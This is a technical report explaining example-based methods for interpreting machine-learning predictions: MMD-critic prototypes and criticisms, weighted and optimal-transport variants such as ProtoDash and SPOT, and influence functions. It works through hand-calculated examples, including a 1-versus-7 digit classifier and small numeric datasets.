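# Explaining model predictions with examples: MMD-critic, influence functions and the effect of training data

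## What it means to explain a prediction with examples

Example-based explanation methods help people understand machine-learning systems by showing them data points. A loan officer who asks why a model turned down an application might see three past applications, whereas most other explanation methods would list features, such as income and age, with a weight for each. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys the methods that draw their examples from real training data and sorts them by how the example relates to the model and to the case being explained.

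This report covers two of these methods, MMD-critic and influence functions. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, which picks typical data points (prototypes) and data points from regions that the prototypes represent badly (criticisms). It describes a dataset but does not by itself attribute predictions to particular data points. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if the model had trained without a given example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them from statistics into modern machine learning. Their estimates are causal, and anyone with enough computing power can check them by removing the example and retraining the model.

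### A small classifier

Suppose a post office wants software to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. It has 200 scanned digits, half of them 1s. Each scan is a 16 by 16 grid of grey values, with a label that a clerk typed in. Each image with its label is a training example, one data point that the model learns from.

The model is a small neural network. It turns the 256 grey values into ten intermediate numbers, and then into a probability that the image shows a 7. The ten numbers are the image's embedding, the vector that represents the image inside the model. Two images that look different can have nearly the same embedding if the network treats them alike.

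The model's parameters are the 2,581 multipliers and offsets in these two steps. They start at random values, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. A common choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.02 when $p$ is 0.98, and 0.73 when $p$ is 0.48. Each example has a gradient, the list of rates at which its loss changes with each parameter. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the average gradient. An image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently tends to have a tiny gradient, so it contributes little to each step, while an image with a high loss can contribute a lot.

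We compare images with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. A widely used one is $k(x,x') = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with $\gamma$ setting how quickly it falls. The points $x$ and $x'$ can be raw pixels or embeddings. Poché and colleagues point out that we can learn something about the data from distances between raw inputs, but little about how the model works internally, so many recent methods measure distance inside the network instead.

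### Three questions that return different examples

A new envelope arrives with a thin, slanting 7 whose top bar is unusually short. The network gives "7" a probability of 0.48 and therefore reads the digit as a 1. This input and the output to be explained make up the query. A clerk who asks for examples that explain the mistake could mean any of three things.

The clerk may want to know what the data are like. Prototypes show typical examples, perhaps a plain upright stroke for the 1s and a 7 with a full top bar. Criticisms show what the prototypes miss, such as a 7 with a line through its stem or a 1 with a foot. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues describe a person who has just received a billion images, and they propose showing that person both majorities and minorities. The selection does not depend on the envelope. If the kernel compares raw pixels, it does not depend on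 the trained network either.

Or the clerk may ask which training examples resemble this query. A nearest-neighbour search by pixel distance returns three thin, slanting 7s with full top bars. Slant and stroke width affect most of the inked pixels, while bar length affects only a few. The network classifies all three correctly, each with a probability of 0.98.

The question of which training examples changed this prediction has a different answer. Among the 200 images is a thick, upright 7 with a short top bar, which a clerk labelled "1" by mistake. To fit that label, the network learned to count a short bar as evidence for a 1. If the post office deletes the image and retrains the network, the probability of "7" on the new envelope rises from 0.48 to 0.53, the reading becomes correct, and the loss on the query falls by about 0.10. The actual change in a prediction after removing one training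 example and retraining is called the leave-one-out effect of that example. A search by pixel distance would not find this image, because a thick upright digit and a thin slanting one have few dark pixels in common.

Deleting any one of the three slanting neighbours barely changes the prediction, because the model's loss on that image was already close to zero and two very similar images remain. The three together may still matter. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that related training examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. The answer to "Which examples changed this prediction?" may therefore differ between single examples and groups.

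The envelope example is invented, but real digits show the same gap between resemblance and influence. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier to separate 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and picked a test image of a 7. Pixel values are never negative, so a plain similarity score between pixels, with its sign set by whether the labels agree, counts every training 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. But by their influence scores, many of the harmful training images, whose removal should lower the loss on the test image, were 7s. Koh and Liang attribute the difference to the fact that influence, unlike the similarity score, gives more weight to training examples with a high loss and accounts for how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. This comparison shows only that the two rankings differ. Finding out which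 one is right about the effects of training requires retraining the model.

### Where the two methods came from

Prototypes come from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that uses solved problems to guide the handling of new ones. In the usual cycle, as Poché and colleagues describe it, a system retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises that solution where it does not fit, and retains whatever is worth keeping. Part of the inspiration came from psychology. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) cites studies which found that experienced fire officers match a new fire to typical fires for which they already know what works. Meanwhile, statisticians had developed clustering methods that also produce typical cases. K-medoids, from 1987, divides data into groups and takes a real data point as the centre of each. The better-known k-means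 uses the average of each group instead, which for many handwritten digits is a blurred image.

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, made a readable summary a goal in its own right. They drew a ball of fixed radius around each candidate prototype and looked for a small set of balls that covered as many training examples of their own class, and as few of other classes, as possible. On 7,291 digits from US mail, their most accurate set kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros but only seven of the 1,005 ones, because people write 0 in more varied ways than 1. Older methods for shrinking a dataset tend to keep the examples on the boundary between classes, which are useful for classifying new points quickly but give a reader a poor idea of what a normal 7 looks like.

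The Bayesian Case Model uses one statistical procedure to find clusters and each cluster's prototype and defining features. Given a set of recipes, it found a chili cluster defined by beer, chili powder and tomato, with "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype. MMD-critic then added the criticisms, on the grounds that people who see only typical cases over-generalise from them.

Influence functions come from a different worry, that a few odd observations can spoil a statistical estimate. The jackknife measures the uncertainty of an estimate by omitting each observation in turn and recalculating. Jaeckel (1972), in a Bell Laboratories memorandum called *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, noted that omitting an observation amounts to giving it a weight of zero. He proposed giving it slightly less weight than the others instead, and studying the limit as the difference shrinks to zero. This replaces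 the long series of recalculations with a derivative. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used essentially the same derivative to study how robust an estimator is to small changes in the data. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) recounts that the two ideas are mathematically identical, despite their different motives.

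Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, applied the thought to fitting a line or plane through data. His measure captures how far the fitted coefficients move when the analyst deletes observation $i$, and he showed that nobody needs to refit anything to compute it:

$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{V(\hat{Y}_i)}{V(R_i)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of coefficients and $t_i$ is the observation's residual (the gap between the observed and fitted values) divided by its standard error. The last fraction is the variance of the fitted value divided by the variance of the residual. It is large when the observation has a heavy weight in the fit, for instance because its inputs are unusual. A point can therefore have a high score because the model fits it badly, because it has a heavy weight in the fit, or because of a combination of the two.

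Cook's example used US employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The model fitted 1956 worst, with a $t$ of 1.83 and a $D$ of 0.23. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, with a smaller $t$ of 1.64 but a $D$ of 0.61. An outlier need not be influential, and a search for outliers alone would have missed 1951. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, extended the analysis to groups of observations. They warned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall pattern. Koh and Liang took their formula for neural networks from this work. The two ingredients they found missing from pixel similarity closely parallel the two factors in Cook's measure.

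### How to judge an explanation made of examples

To explain the error by the mislabelled 7 is to claim that the network would have read the envelope correctly without it. Influence functions are naturally judged by whether such claims are true, which retraining can test. Prototypes don't support a causal claim like this, but we can test how well they represent the data, for instance by giving each new image the label of its nearest prototype. Bien and Tibshirani did this with the mail digits and got an error rate of 2.49% with 3,372 prototypes, compared with 3.09% with the full training set. The 2.49% is somewhat optimistic because they picked the best result from a range of settings. The test also only covers how well the prototypes represent the dataset, so a set could pass it without showing anything about why some other model misread an envelope.

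An example can cause a prediction without seeming relevant to a person. The thick upright 7 caused the error, but a clerk who saw it beside the envelope might well dismiss it, at least until someone pointed to the short bar. An example that does seem relevant can be more misleading, because the person may draw the wrong lesson from it. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour makes them similar, while the model relies on the shape.

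A useful explanation should also be stable, meaning that similar queries should produce similar explanations. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, measure this by the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, among inputs close to the query. For lists of examples, a simpler check is to count how many examples two lists share. Stability alone does not make an explanation useful, since prototypes that ignore the query are the same for every query. A true causal claim can also be unstable, because the effect of a training example depends on the model's architecture, the rest of the training set and even the random seed, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note. Deleting the mislabelled 7 might correct one network but not another that differs only in its random starting values. Vidal and Ferry (2026),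 in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn more generally that explanations produced after training can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

Only an experiment with people can show whether the examples help them, and asking for their opinions is not enough. To test the Bayesian Case Model, Kim and colleagues had 24 participants sort recipes into groups using only the ingredients. Half of the questions represented each group by the ingredients of one prototype recipe, and the other half by a list of the group's most characteristic ingredients, as found by a standard topic model. Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with the lists, and they took about as long with either. In the questionnaires, however, they reported no significant preference.

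Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation, but an explanation can also convince people of a wrong prediction. They think influential examples are harder to interpret than similar ones, and that it is unclear whether influential examples help build trust. The recipe experiment does not resolve this, because it tested whether people understood groups in a dataset, not whether they could anticipate or correct a model's predictions.

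## How MMD-critic selects prototypes and criticisms

The user gives MMD-critic a dataset, a kernel, and the number of prototypes and criticisms to return. It first picks a set of prototypes whose distribution matches that of the full dataset as closely as possible. It then picks criticisms from the regions where the two distributions differ most. The procedure can run without labels.

### Choosing the prototypes

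Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a kernel-based distance between two sets of points, here the dataset and the prototypes. Any function that assigns a number to each point has an average over each set. The MMD is the largest difference between these two averages for any function in a family determined by the kernel. If the two sets are distributed alike, the averages are close for every function in the family, so the MMD is close to zero.

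Nobody has to search through these functions, because the square of the MMD has a simple formula. For $n$ data points $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$, Kim and colleagues estimate it as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(x_i,x_j)\;-\;\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x_i,z_j)\;+\;\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m}k(z_i,z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity of the data points to each other, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second is twice the average similarity between data points and prototypes. It is subtracted, so the discrepancy is lower when the prototypes are in crowded regions. The third is the average similarity of the prototypes to each other, which raises the discrepancy when two of them are near-duplicates. Without this term, the method could put all its prototypes in the most crowded part of the data.

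Suppose, for example, that seven points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9, 10, 11 and 20, and the kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two points. A point has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.61 to a point one unit away, 0.14 to a point two units away, and nearly 0 to any point in another cluster.

MMD-critic chooses prototypes with a greedy search. At each step it adds the point that gives the lowest MMD², and it never removes a point it has added. Trying every possible set of prototypes is infeasible for real data, since there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 points from 1,000.

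On the line, 1 and 10 tie as the first prototype because each has a close neighbour on both sides. Suppose the search selects 1. It then adds 10, which gives an MMD² of 0.121, compared with 0.294 for adding 20 and 0.491 for adding 0, which largely repeats 1. If the user wants a third prototype, the search adds 20. A second point from either cluster would make the match worse than with two prototypes.

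| Prototypes | Data with data | Data with prototypes (subtracted) | Prototypes with prototypes | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 0.621 |
| 1, 10 | 0.253 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.121 |
| 1, 10, 20 | 0.253 | 0.517 | 0.333 | 0.069 |
| 1, 10, 20, 0 | 0.253 | 0.512 | 0.326 | 0.067 |

The last column can help in choosing the number of prototypes. The discrepancy falls steeply up to the third prototype and hardly at all after that, so three is a sensible number. Real datasets often have no such clear bend, and the choice may instead depend on how many examples the user is willing to look at.

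### Choosing the criticisms

Among the functions in the definition of MMD, one produces the largest difference between the two averages. This is the witness function. Up to a scale factor, its value at a point $x$ is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x,z_j)$$

The witness function at $x$ is the average similarity of $x$ to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means the prototypes under-represent the region around $x$, and a negative value means they over-represent it.

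With 1 and 10 as prototypes, the witness function is 0.14 at 20, which has no prototype nearby. It is about −0.05 at 0, 2, 9 and 11. These values are negative mainly because each prototype represents half of the data, while its cluster holds only three of the seven points. MMD-critic ranks candidates by the absolute value of the witness function, so 20 becomes the first criticism. The prototypes have a larger absolute value, at −0.18, but they are not candidates.

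If the user wants several criticisms, the absolute value alone could return several copies of the same oddity. Kim and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards diversity, and choose the set $C$ that maximises

$$\sum_{x\in C}|f(x)|+\log\det K_{C}$$

Here $K_C$ is the table of kernel values among the criticisms. Its determinant is 1 when the criticisms are completely dissimilar and falls towards 0 as two of them become identical, so its logarithm falls from 0 towards minus infinity. Another greedy search builds the set. After it picks 20, the points 0, 2, 9 and 11 tie. If it picks 0 next, adding 2 would lower the log-determinant by 0.018, while adding 9 or 11 would leave it unchanged, so the third criticism comes from the other cluster. This diversity term can easily outweigh the witness values. Two criticisms one unit apart would lower it by 0.46, over three times the witness value at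 20.

Whether a point is a criticism depends on how many prototypes the user requests. The point 20 is the criticism when there are two prototypes, but it becomes a prototype when there are three. The next criticism is then one of 0, 2, 9 and 11, which are ordinary members of their clusters, and its absolute witness value is only 0.047. MMD-critic returns as many criticisms as the user requests even when nothing in the data is badly represented, so the witness values are worth checking along with the examples.

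### The guarantee and the cost

Greedy search can miss the best set, because a point that looks good on its own may combine badly with later ones. Kim and colleagues rely on a 1978 theorem that limits how far greedy search can fall short when the score is submodular. A score is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a point to a set raises the score by at least as much as adding the same point to a larger set that contains the first one. If the score is also zero for the empty set and never falls as the set grows, greedy search reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for that number of points. Kim and colleagues' score, $J$, is the first term of the formula minus MMD², so a low discrepancy means a high score.

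The price is a strict condition on the kernel. In Kim and colleagues' proof, no kernel value may be negative, every point must have the same similarity $k^*$ to itself, and a point's similarities to all the others must add up to less than $k^*$. On top of that, the similarity between any two different points may be at most

$$\frac{k^*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}$$

For 1,000 points and $k^*=1$, this limit is about one billionth. For the seven points on the line, it is 1/424, or about 0.0024, far below the similarity of 0.61 between neighbouring points. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof also contains a looser limit for users who want only a few prototypes. For 10 prototypes from 1,000 points, that limit is about 0.0007.

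A Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma d^2)$ meets the condition on any dataset without duplicates if $\gamma$ is large enough. But then each point resembles only itself, and all sets of $m$ prototypes score almost the same, so it hardly matters which one the search returns. The theorem usually does not apply to kernels wide enough to detect clusters.

The proof also has a gap at the first step, because its formulas hold only for sets that already contain a point. The score falls from 0 for the empty set to −0.37 for the single prototype 1. It also falls at this step with any other kernel that meets the condition, once there are at least four data points. A version of the bound still holds for the improvement after the first prototype. With ten prototypes, greedy search achieves at least 61% of the improvement that was still possible after the first.

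MMD-critic's largest computation is comparing all pairs of data points, whose similarities fill an $n$ by $n$ kernel matrix. For a million points, the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes per entry. A program can avoid storing the whole matrix, because the search uses only each point's average similarity to the data and its similarity to the prototypes chosen so far. The program still has to compare every pair once to compute the averages, but after that each new prototype takes only one pass over the candidates.

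### Tests on digits and dogs

The guarantee rarely covers the kernels people would want to use, so the evidence for MMD-critic's prototypes has to come from experiments. Kim and colleagues repeated Bien and Tibshirani's nearest-prototype test on the USPS dataset of digits from US mail, comparing two versions of the kernel. The global kernel is a Gaussian on the raw pixels and ignores the labels. The local kernel is the same except that it equals zero for two images with different labels, so similarity between images of different digits doesn't affect which prototypes are selected.

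The local kernel can help choose prototypes but not classify test images. It is above zero only when two images have the same label, so every test image would be classified correctly. Kim and colleagues therefore used the global kernel for all test images.

With up to about 4,000 prototypes, MMD-critic made about as many errors as, or fewer than, k-medoids and Bien and Tibshirani's method. The global kernel did slightly better than the local one, although it used less information. MMD-critic was particularly good at choosing the first few prototypes, which matter most in a summary that a person will read. The classifier ignores the criticisms, so these results provide no evidence about them. As one reviewer objected, Kim and colleagues' paper does not compare the criticisms with the output of any method for finding outliers.

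The evidence for the criticisms is mostly pictures. Among the digits, the prototypes show common ways of writing each numeral and the criticisms show outliers. Kim and colleagues also ran the method on photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Here the kernel compared embeddings, 2,048 numbers per photograph from an existing image classifier. For one breed, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph and dogs in motion. For the other, they included dogs in costumes, which Kim and colleagues describe as unusual but potentially frequent. These choices are easy to interpret, but there are only a handful, and the interpretation is the researchers' own. Their small pilot study with people is the only test in the paper of whether such examples help anyone.

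### Weighted prototypes and optimal transport

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight. With 1, 10 and 20 as prototypes, the lone point at 20 counts for as much as 1 or 10, each of which stands for three data points. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let the weights vary. For a given set of prototypes, their method finds the weights $w$, none of them negative, that maximise

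$$w^\top\mu-\tfrac12\,w^\top K w$$

where $\mu$ lists each prototype's average similarity to the data and $K$ contains the prototypes' similarities to each other. To choose the next prototype, ProtoDash takes the point whose average similarity to the data is highest after subtracting what the weighted prototypes already account for. It then recalculates all the weights. On the line it picks 1, 10 and 20, as MMD-critic does, but with weights of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.14.

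An extra prototype can no longer make the match worse, because its weight can be zero. The kernel values also no longer have to meet a strict limit, so any symmetric positive definite kernel will work. But the score is only weakly submodular, meaning that returns may increase to a limited degree. The guarantee becomes $1-e^{-3c\gamma/4C}$, where $\gamma$ measures how close the score is to being submodular, and $c$ and $C$ are bounds on how sharply it curves. If $c$ is half of $C$ and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the guarantee is only 17% of the optimum. Near-duplicates in the data can push $c$, and therefore the guarantee, towards zero. A slower variant, ProtoGreedy, has a better bound, but the two performed almost identically in the experiments.

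ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used it to select 200 prototypes from 1,500 MNIST digits to represent target sets of 5,420 images, in which one digit made up from a tenth to all of the images. On balanced targets, ProtoDash was slightly worse than k-medoids at nearest-prototype classification. As the targets became more lopsided, it did far better than k-medoids because it picked more examples of the common digit. The comparison favours ProtoDash, since MMD-critic and k-medoids chose their prototypes without regard to the target set.

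A retail experiment used the same ability on a larger scale. ProtoDash searched roughly 80 million online customers and selected about 1.5 million regular customers who best represented the members of a loyalty scheme. A model trained on these and the loyalty members predicted spending better than one trained on everybody. The retailer's experts reported that 83 of the 100 highest-weighted prototypes joined the scheme the following year. In the previous year, 9,878 regular customers had joined, or about one in 8,000. But the prototypes visited often and spent heavily, so a simple list of the most active customers might also have done well.

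The paper's health example draws a causal conclusion that the method can't support. Gurumoorthy and colleagues ranked 40 US health questionnaires by how well ten prototypes from each represented the others. The questionnaire on early childhood best represented the one on income, and they describe this as a finding that early childhood affects income. They cite a separate study of social mobility in support, but the ranking measures only how alike two sets of answers are. It would be the same if income affected childhood or if some third factor affected both.

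Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, in *SPOT*, replace MMD with optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place. For prototype selection the problem becomes very simple. Each data point goes to its most similar prototype, and the score of a set $P$ is the average of these similarities:

$$f(P)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i\in P}S_{ij}$$

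Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between candidate $i$ and data point $j$. Each prototype's weight is the share of the data assigned to it. If the prototypes are 1 and 10, the data point 20 is assigned to 10, and the weights are 3/7 and 4/7. Adding 20 as a third prototype changes the weights to 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7.

This score is submodular for any choice of similarity, so greedy search always has the 63% guarantee. When the candidates and the data are the same set, the problem is exactly k-medoids. Returning to this older objective therefore avoids the theoretical problem with MMD-critic, and the greedy search is also fast. On ImageNet embeddings, SPOT's greedy search took 55.0 seconds on average, compared with 710.5 for MMD-critic and 911.4 for ProtoDash. Adding ten prototypes at a time cut SPOT's time to 5.7 seconds with little loss of quality.

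In nearest-prototype classification on MNIST, USPS and ImageNet, SPOT was more accurate than MMD-critic and ProtoDash at every number of prototypes tested. Another experiment used photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources, including a webcam and the online shop Amazon. Each method chose 20 prototypes from one source to classify images from another. Average accuracy was 86.3% for SPOT, 73.0% for MMD-critic and 72.1% for ProtoDash, so ProtoDash's weights gave it no advantage over MMD-critic in this experiment.

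Part of SPOT's lead came from a second step that shifts the prototypes towards the new source before classifying. When Gurumoorthy and colleagues added this step to MMD-critic, its accuracy rose to 77.4%. SPOT has no criticism step, but the researchers used one similar to MMD-critic's witness function and found plausible outliers among the MNIST digits. A user can therefore combine MMD-critic's criticisms with prototypes chosen by another method.

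### How the method is applied to a trained model

MMD-critic can reveal something about the post office's network only if the kernel or the embedding comes from the network, or if someone looks at what the network predicts for the selected examples.

It is easy to use the model's own embedding: the user passes every image through the network, records the numbers at an intermediate layer, and computes the kernel from them. The open-source library Xplique supports this directly, as documented in DEEL's *MMDCritic*. The prototypes then stand for groups of images that the network represents similarly, and the criticisms are images that it represents differently from the prototypes. In the post office's network, a thin 7 and a thick 7 might share a prototype because thickness doesn't affect the ten intermediate numbers. Kim and colleagues suggest going further with a model-dependent kernel, such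 as the Fisher kernel, which compares points by their gradients.

The explanation now depends partly on the choice of network and layer. In the dog example, Kim and colleagues used an embedding from a classifier to get a sensible measure of similarity between photographs, not to examine the classifier. The same pictures could appear in a report on the data or on the network, and a reader would need to know which was intended. An embedding also shows only which inputs the network represents similarly, not how those representations arose.

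*TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses MMD-critic as part of a method for explaining image classifiers. The method trains a second, smaller network to compress the activations at an intermediate layer of the classifier into 32 numbers, and treats these numbers as concepts, such as an eye or an ear. MMD-critic then selects training images to illustrate each concept, and the user sees five of them beside the part of the query image where the concept appears.

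Their main quality measure compares the classifier's predictions from the original activations with its predictions from the compressed and restored ones. The score for the Australian kelpie, a dog breed, was 98.9%, which is evidence that the 32 numbers preserve most of what the classifier needs. The score does not test the prototypes, because it would be the same if the five images were badly chosen.

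The other approach works with any kernel and requires no access to the model's internals. The user selects prototypes and criticisms, runs the model on them, and looks at the errors. If the post office's network misreads a prototype, it probably has trouble with a common style of writing. If it misreads a criticism, such as a 7 with a line through its stem, the clerks know to check other crossed 7s. They may also notice wrong labels, since they can look more closely at twenty images than at two hundred. The number of errors among the criticisms is not an estimate of the network's error rate, because the method chose those images for being unusual. An error on a crossed 7 also does not show that a shortage of crossed 7s in the training set caused it, although that is a natural guess and can be tested by adding some and retraining.

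*What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) uses the same ideas to compare the examples that people choose to represent a category with those that algorithms choose from the embeddings of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. One algorithm ranks images by their average similarity to the whole dataset. This corresponds to MMD's second term without the third, so on the line its third choice would be a neighbour of 1 or 10 and never 20. Another maximises how well the chosen set covers the data, using essentially the same objective as k-medoids and SPOT, and would choose 20. Scoring these qualities separately lets researchers study what people value in an example, whereas MMD-critic fixes the balance between them in advance.

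*SAMOSA* (2025) is about active learning, in which an algorithm selects the unlabelled examples that people should label next. It compares prototypes to typical samples and criticisms to atypical ones, and suggests that seeing atypical samples might help annotators make fewer mistakes. Its experiments assume perfect annotators, so they do not test this suggestion.

In *CRUMB* (2026), the selected examples affect predictions. The model is a prior-fitted network, which reads a set of labelled training examples together with each query and predicts the query's label without further training. Large training sets make this slow, so CRUMB groups the queries into clusters and greedily picks a small training subset for each cluster to minimise the MMD between the two. It can stop adding examples once they barely reduce the MMD.

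The network uses only the chosen subset of the training set when it makes a prediction, so the other training examples have no direct influence on the answer. A nearest-prototype classifier links example and prediction even more closely, because its label comes from a single prototype. Both links exist because the designers built the predictor around the selected examples.

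## How an influence function estimates the effect of one training example

Most models, such as regressions and neural networks, have no built-in link between a training example and a prediction, because every example affects the same parameters. Measuring the effect of leaving out each of the post office's 200 digits in turn would take 200 more training runs. An influence function estimates these effects from the parameters the model already has.

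### The derivation

Koh and Liang start from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples:

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

They then give one example, $z$, a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new parameters $\theta_\varepsilon$ minimise $R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. A smooth function has a gradient of zero at its minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

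Solving this exactly would mean retraining. But if $\varepsilon$ is small, the new parameters are close to the old ones, and the shift $\Delta=\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta$ is small too. To first order, each gradient at the new parameters equals the gradient at the old ones plus a matrix of second derivatives times $\Delta$:

$$\big[\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta\big]+\varepsilon\big[\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta\big]\approx 0$$

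Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss at $\hat\theta$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ was the old minimum. The last term multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $\Delta$, both of them small, so it is negligible. That leaves $H\Delta\approx-\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and therefore

$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

By the chain rule, a small shift $\Delta$ changes the loss on a query $q$ by $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence score:

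$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Extra weight on $z$ pushes the parameters against the gradient $\nabla L(z)$, more strongly when the gradient is large. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the training loss curves sharply and large where it is nearly flat. The query's gradient then gives the effect of this change on the query's loss. An example can change the parameters a lot and still have a score of zero if the change is in a direction that doesn't affect the query's loss. For large models, the inverse Hessian takes the most computation.

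A positive score means that extra weight on the example raises the query's loss, so the example is harmful to that query, and a negative score means that it is helpful. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leave out the minus sign, so their helpful examples have positive scores.

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss, so we remove one by setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, which brings its weight to zero. The other examples keep their weights of $1/n$ instead of $1/(n-1)$, but this only scales the loss by a constant, which does not move its minimum. The predicted leave-one-out effect on the query's loss is therefore $-\mathcal I(z,q)/n$.

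The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. Koh and Liang also assume that the Hessian there is invertible, and they describe their argument as not fully rigorous. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) derives the result from the implicit function theorem, which guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly as the example's weight changes. The derivative also exists under weaker conditions. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, require only a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, although the "retrained model" then means the nearby solution, which may not be the best one. Neural networks usually violate even these conditions.

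### A case worked by hand

Suppose the training set is 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number $\theta$ whose loss on a value $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta=4$. The gradient of the loss on $x$ is $\theta-x$, which at $\hat\theta$ is −6 for the value 10. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so $H=1$.

Extra weight on 10 therefore shifts the fitted value at a rate of $-1\times(-6)=6$ per unit of weight. Removing 10 corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/4$, so the predicted shift is −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the fitted value falls from 4 to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

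When the query is the value 2, its loss and gradient are both 2. The training example 10 has an influence score of $-2\times1\times(-6)=12$, so it is harmful, and the predicted change in the query's loss from removing it is $-12/4=-3$. Removing it actually lowers the loss by only 2, from 2 to 0. The loss could not fall by 3, because a squared error cannot be negative.

There are two separate errors here. The first is that the predicted shift is too small, because the formula uses a Hessian that still includes the example. Removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, and the same push against the remaining three quarters moves the fitted value by $-1.5/0.75=-2$. For any $\varepsilon$, the exact shift is

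$$\frac{6\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}=6\varepsilon-6\varepsilon^2+6\varepsilon^3-\dots$$

At $\varepsilon=-1/4$ the terms are −1.5, −0.375, −0.094 and so on, which add up to −2. An influence function uses only the first term, −1.5. *Discriminative Jackknife* (2020) describes how removing an example changes a model's parameters with a similar series in powers of $1/n$, where the later terms are higher-order influence functions.

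Geertsema and Geertsema's analysis gives another way to understand this error. They show that, to first order, deleting an example has the same effect as changing its target value to the model's prediction. If we change 10 to the prediction, 4, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, a shift of exactly −1.5. The 4 is still included in the mean, which is therefore higher than it would be if we deleted the value.

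The second error comes from the query's loss. The formula uses a constant slope of 2, but the slope flattens as the fitted value approaches 2. At the predicted value of 2.5, the loss is 0.125, so it has fallen by 1.875, not 3. Predicting the new parameters first and then computing the query's loss from them would be more accurate here. The two errors partly cancel, since the true shift of −2 multiplied by the original slope would give −4, which is even further from the true change in loss.

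### Why the error shrinks with more data

If we copy each of the four values 10 or 100 times, the mean stays at 4. We can then remove one copy of the value 10 from the larger set.

| Training examples | Predicted shift | True shift | Predicted change in query loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| 40 | −0.15 | −0.1538 | −0.3 | −0.2959 |
| 400 | −0.015 | −0.01504 | −0.03 | −0.02996 |

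The predicted shift is $-6/n$ and the true shift is $-6/(n-1)$. With ten times as much data, the effect is about ten times smaller and the error is about a hundred times smaller, so the error also shrinks relative to the effect.

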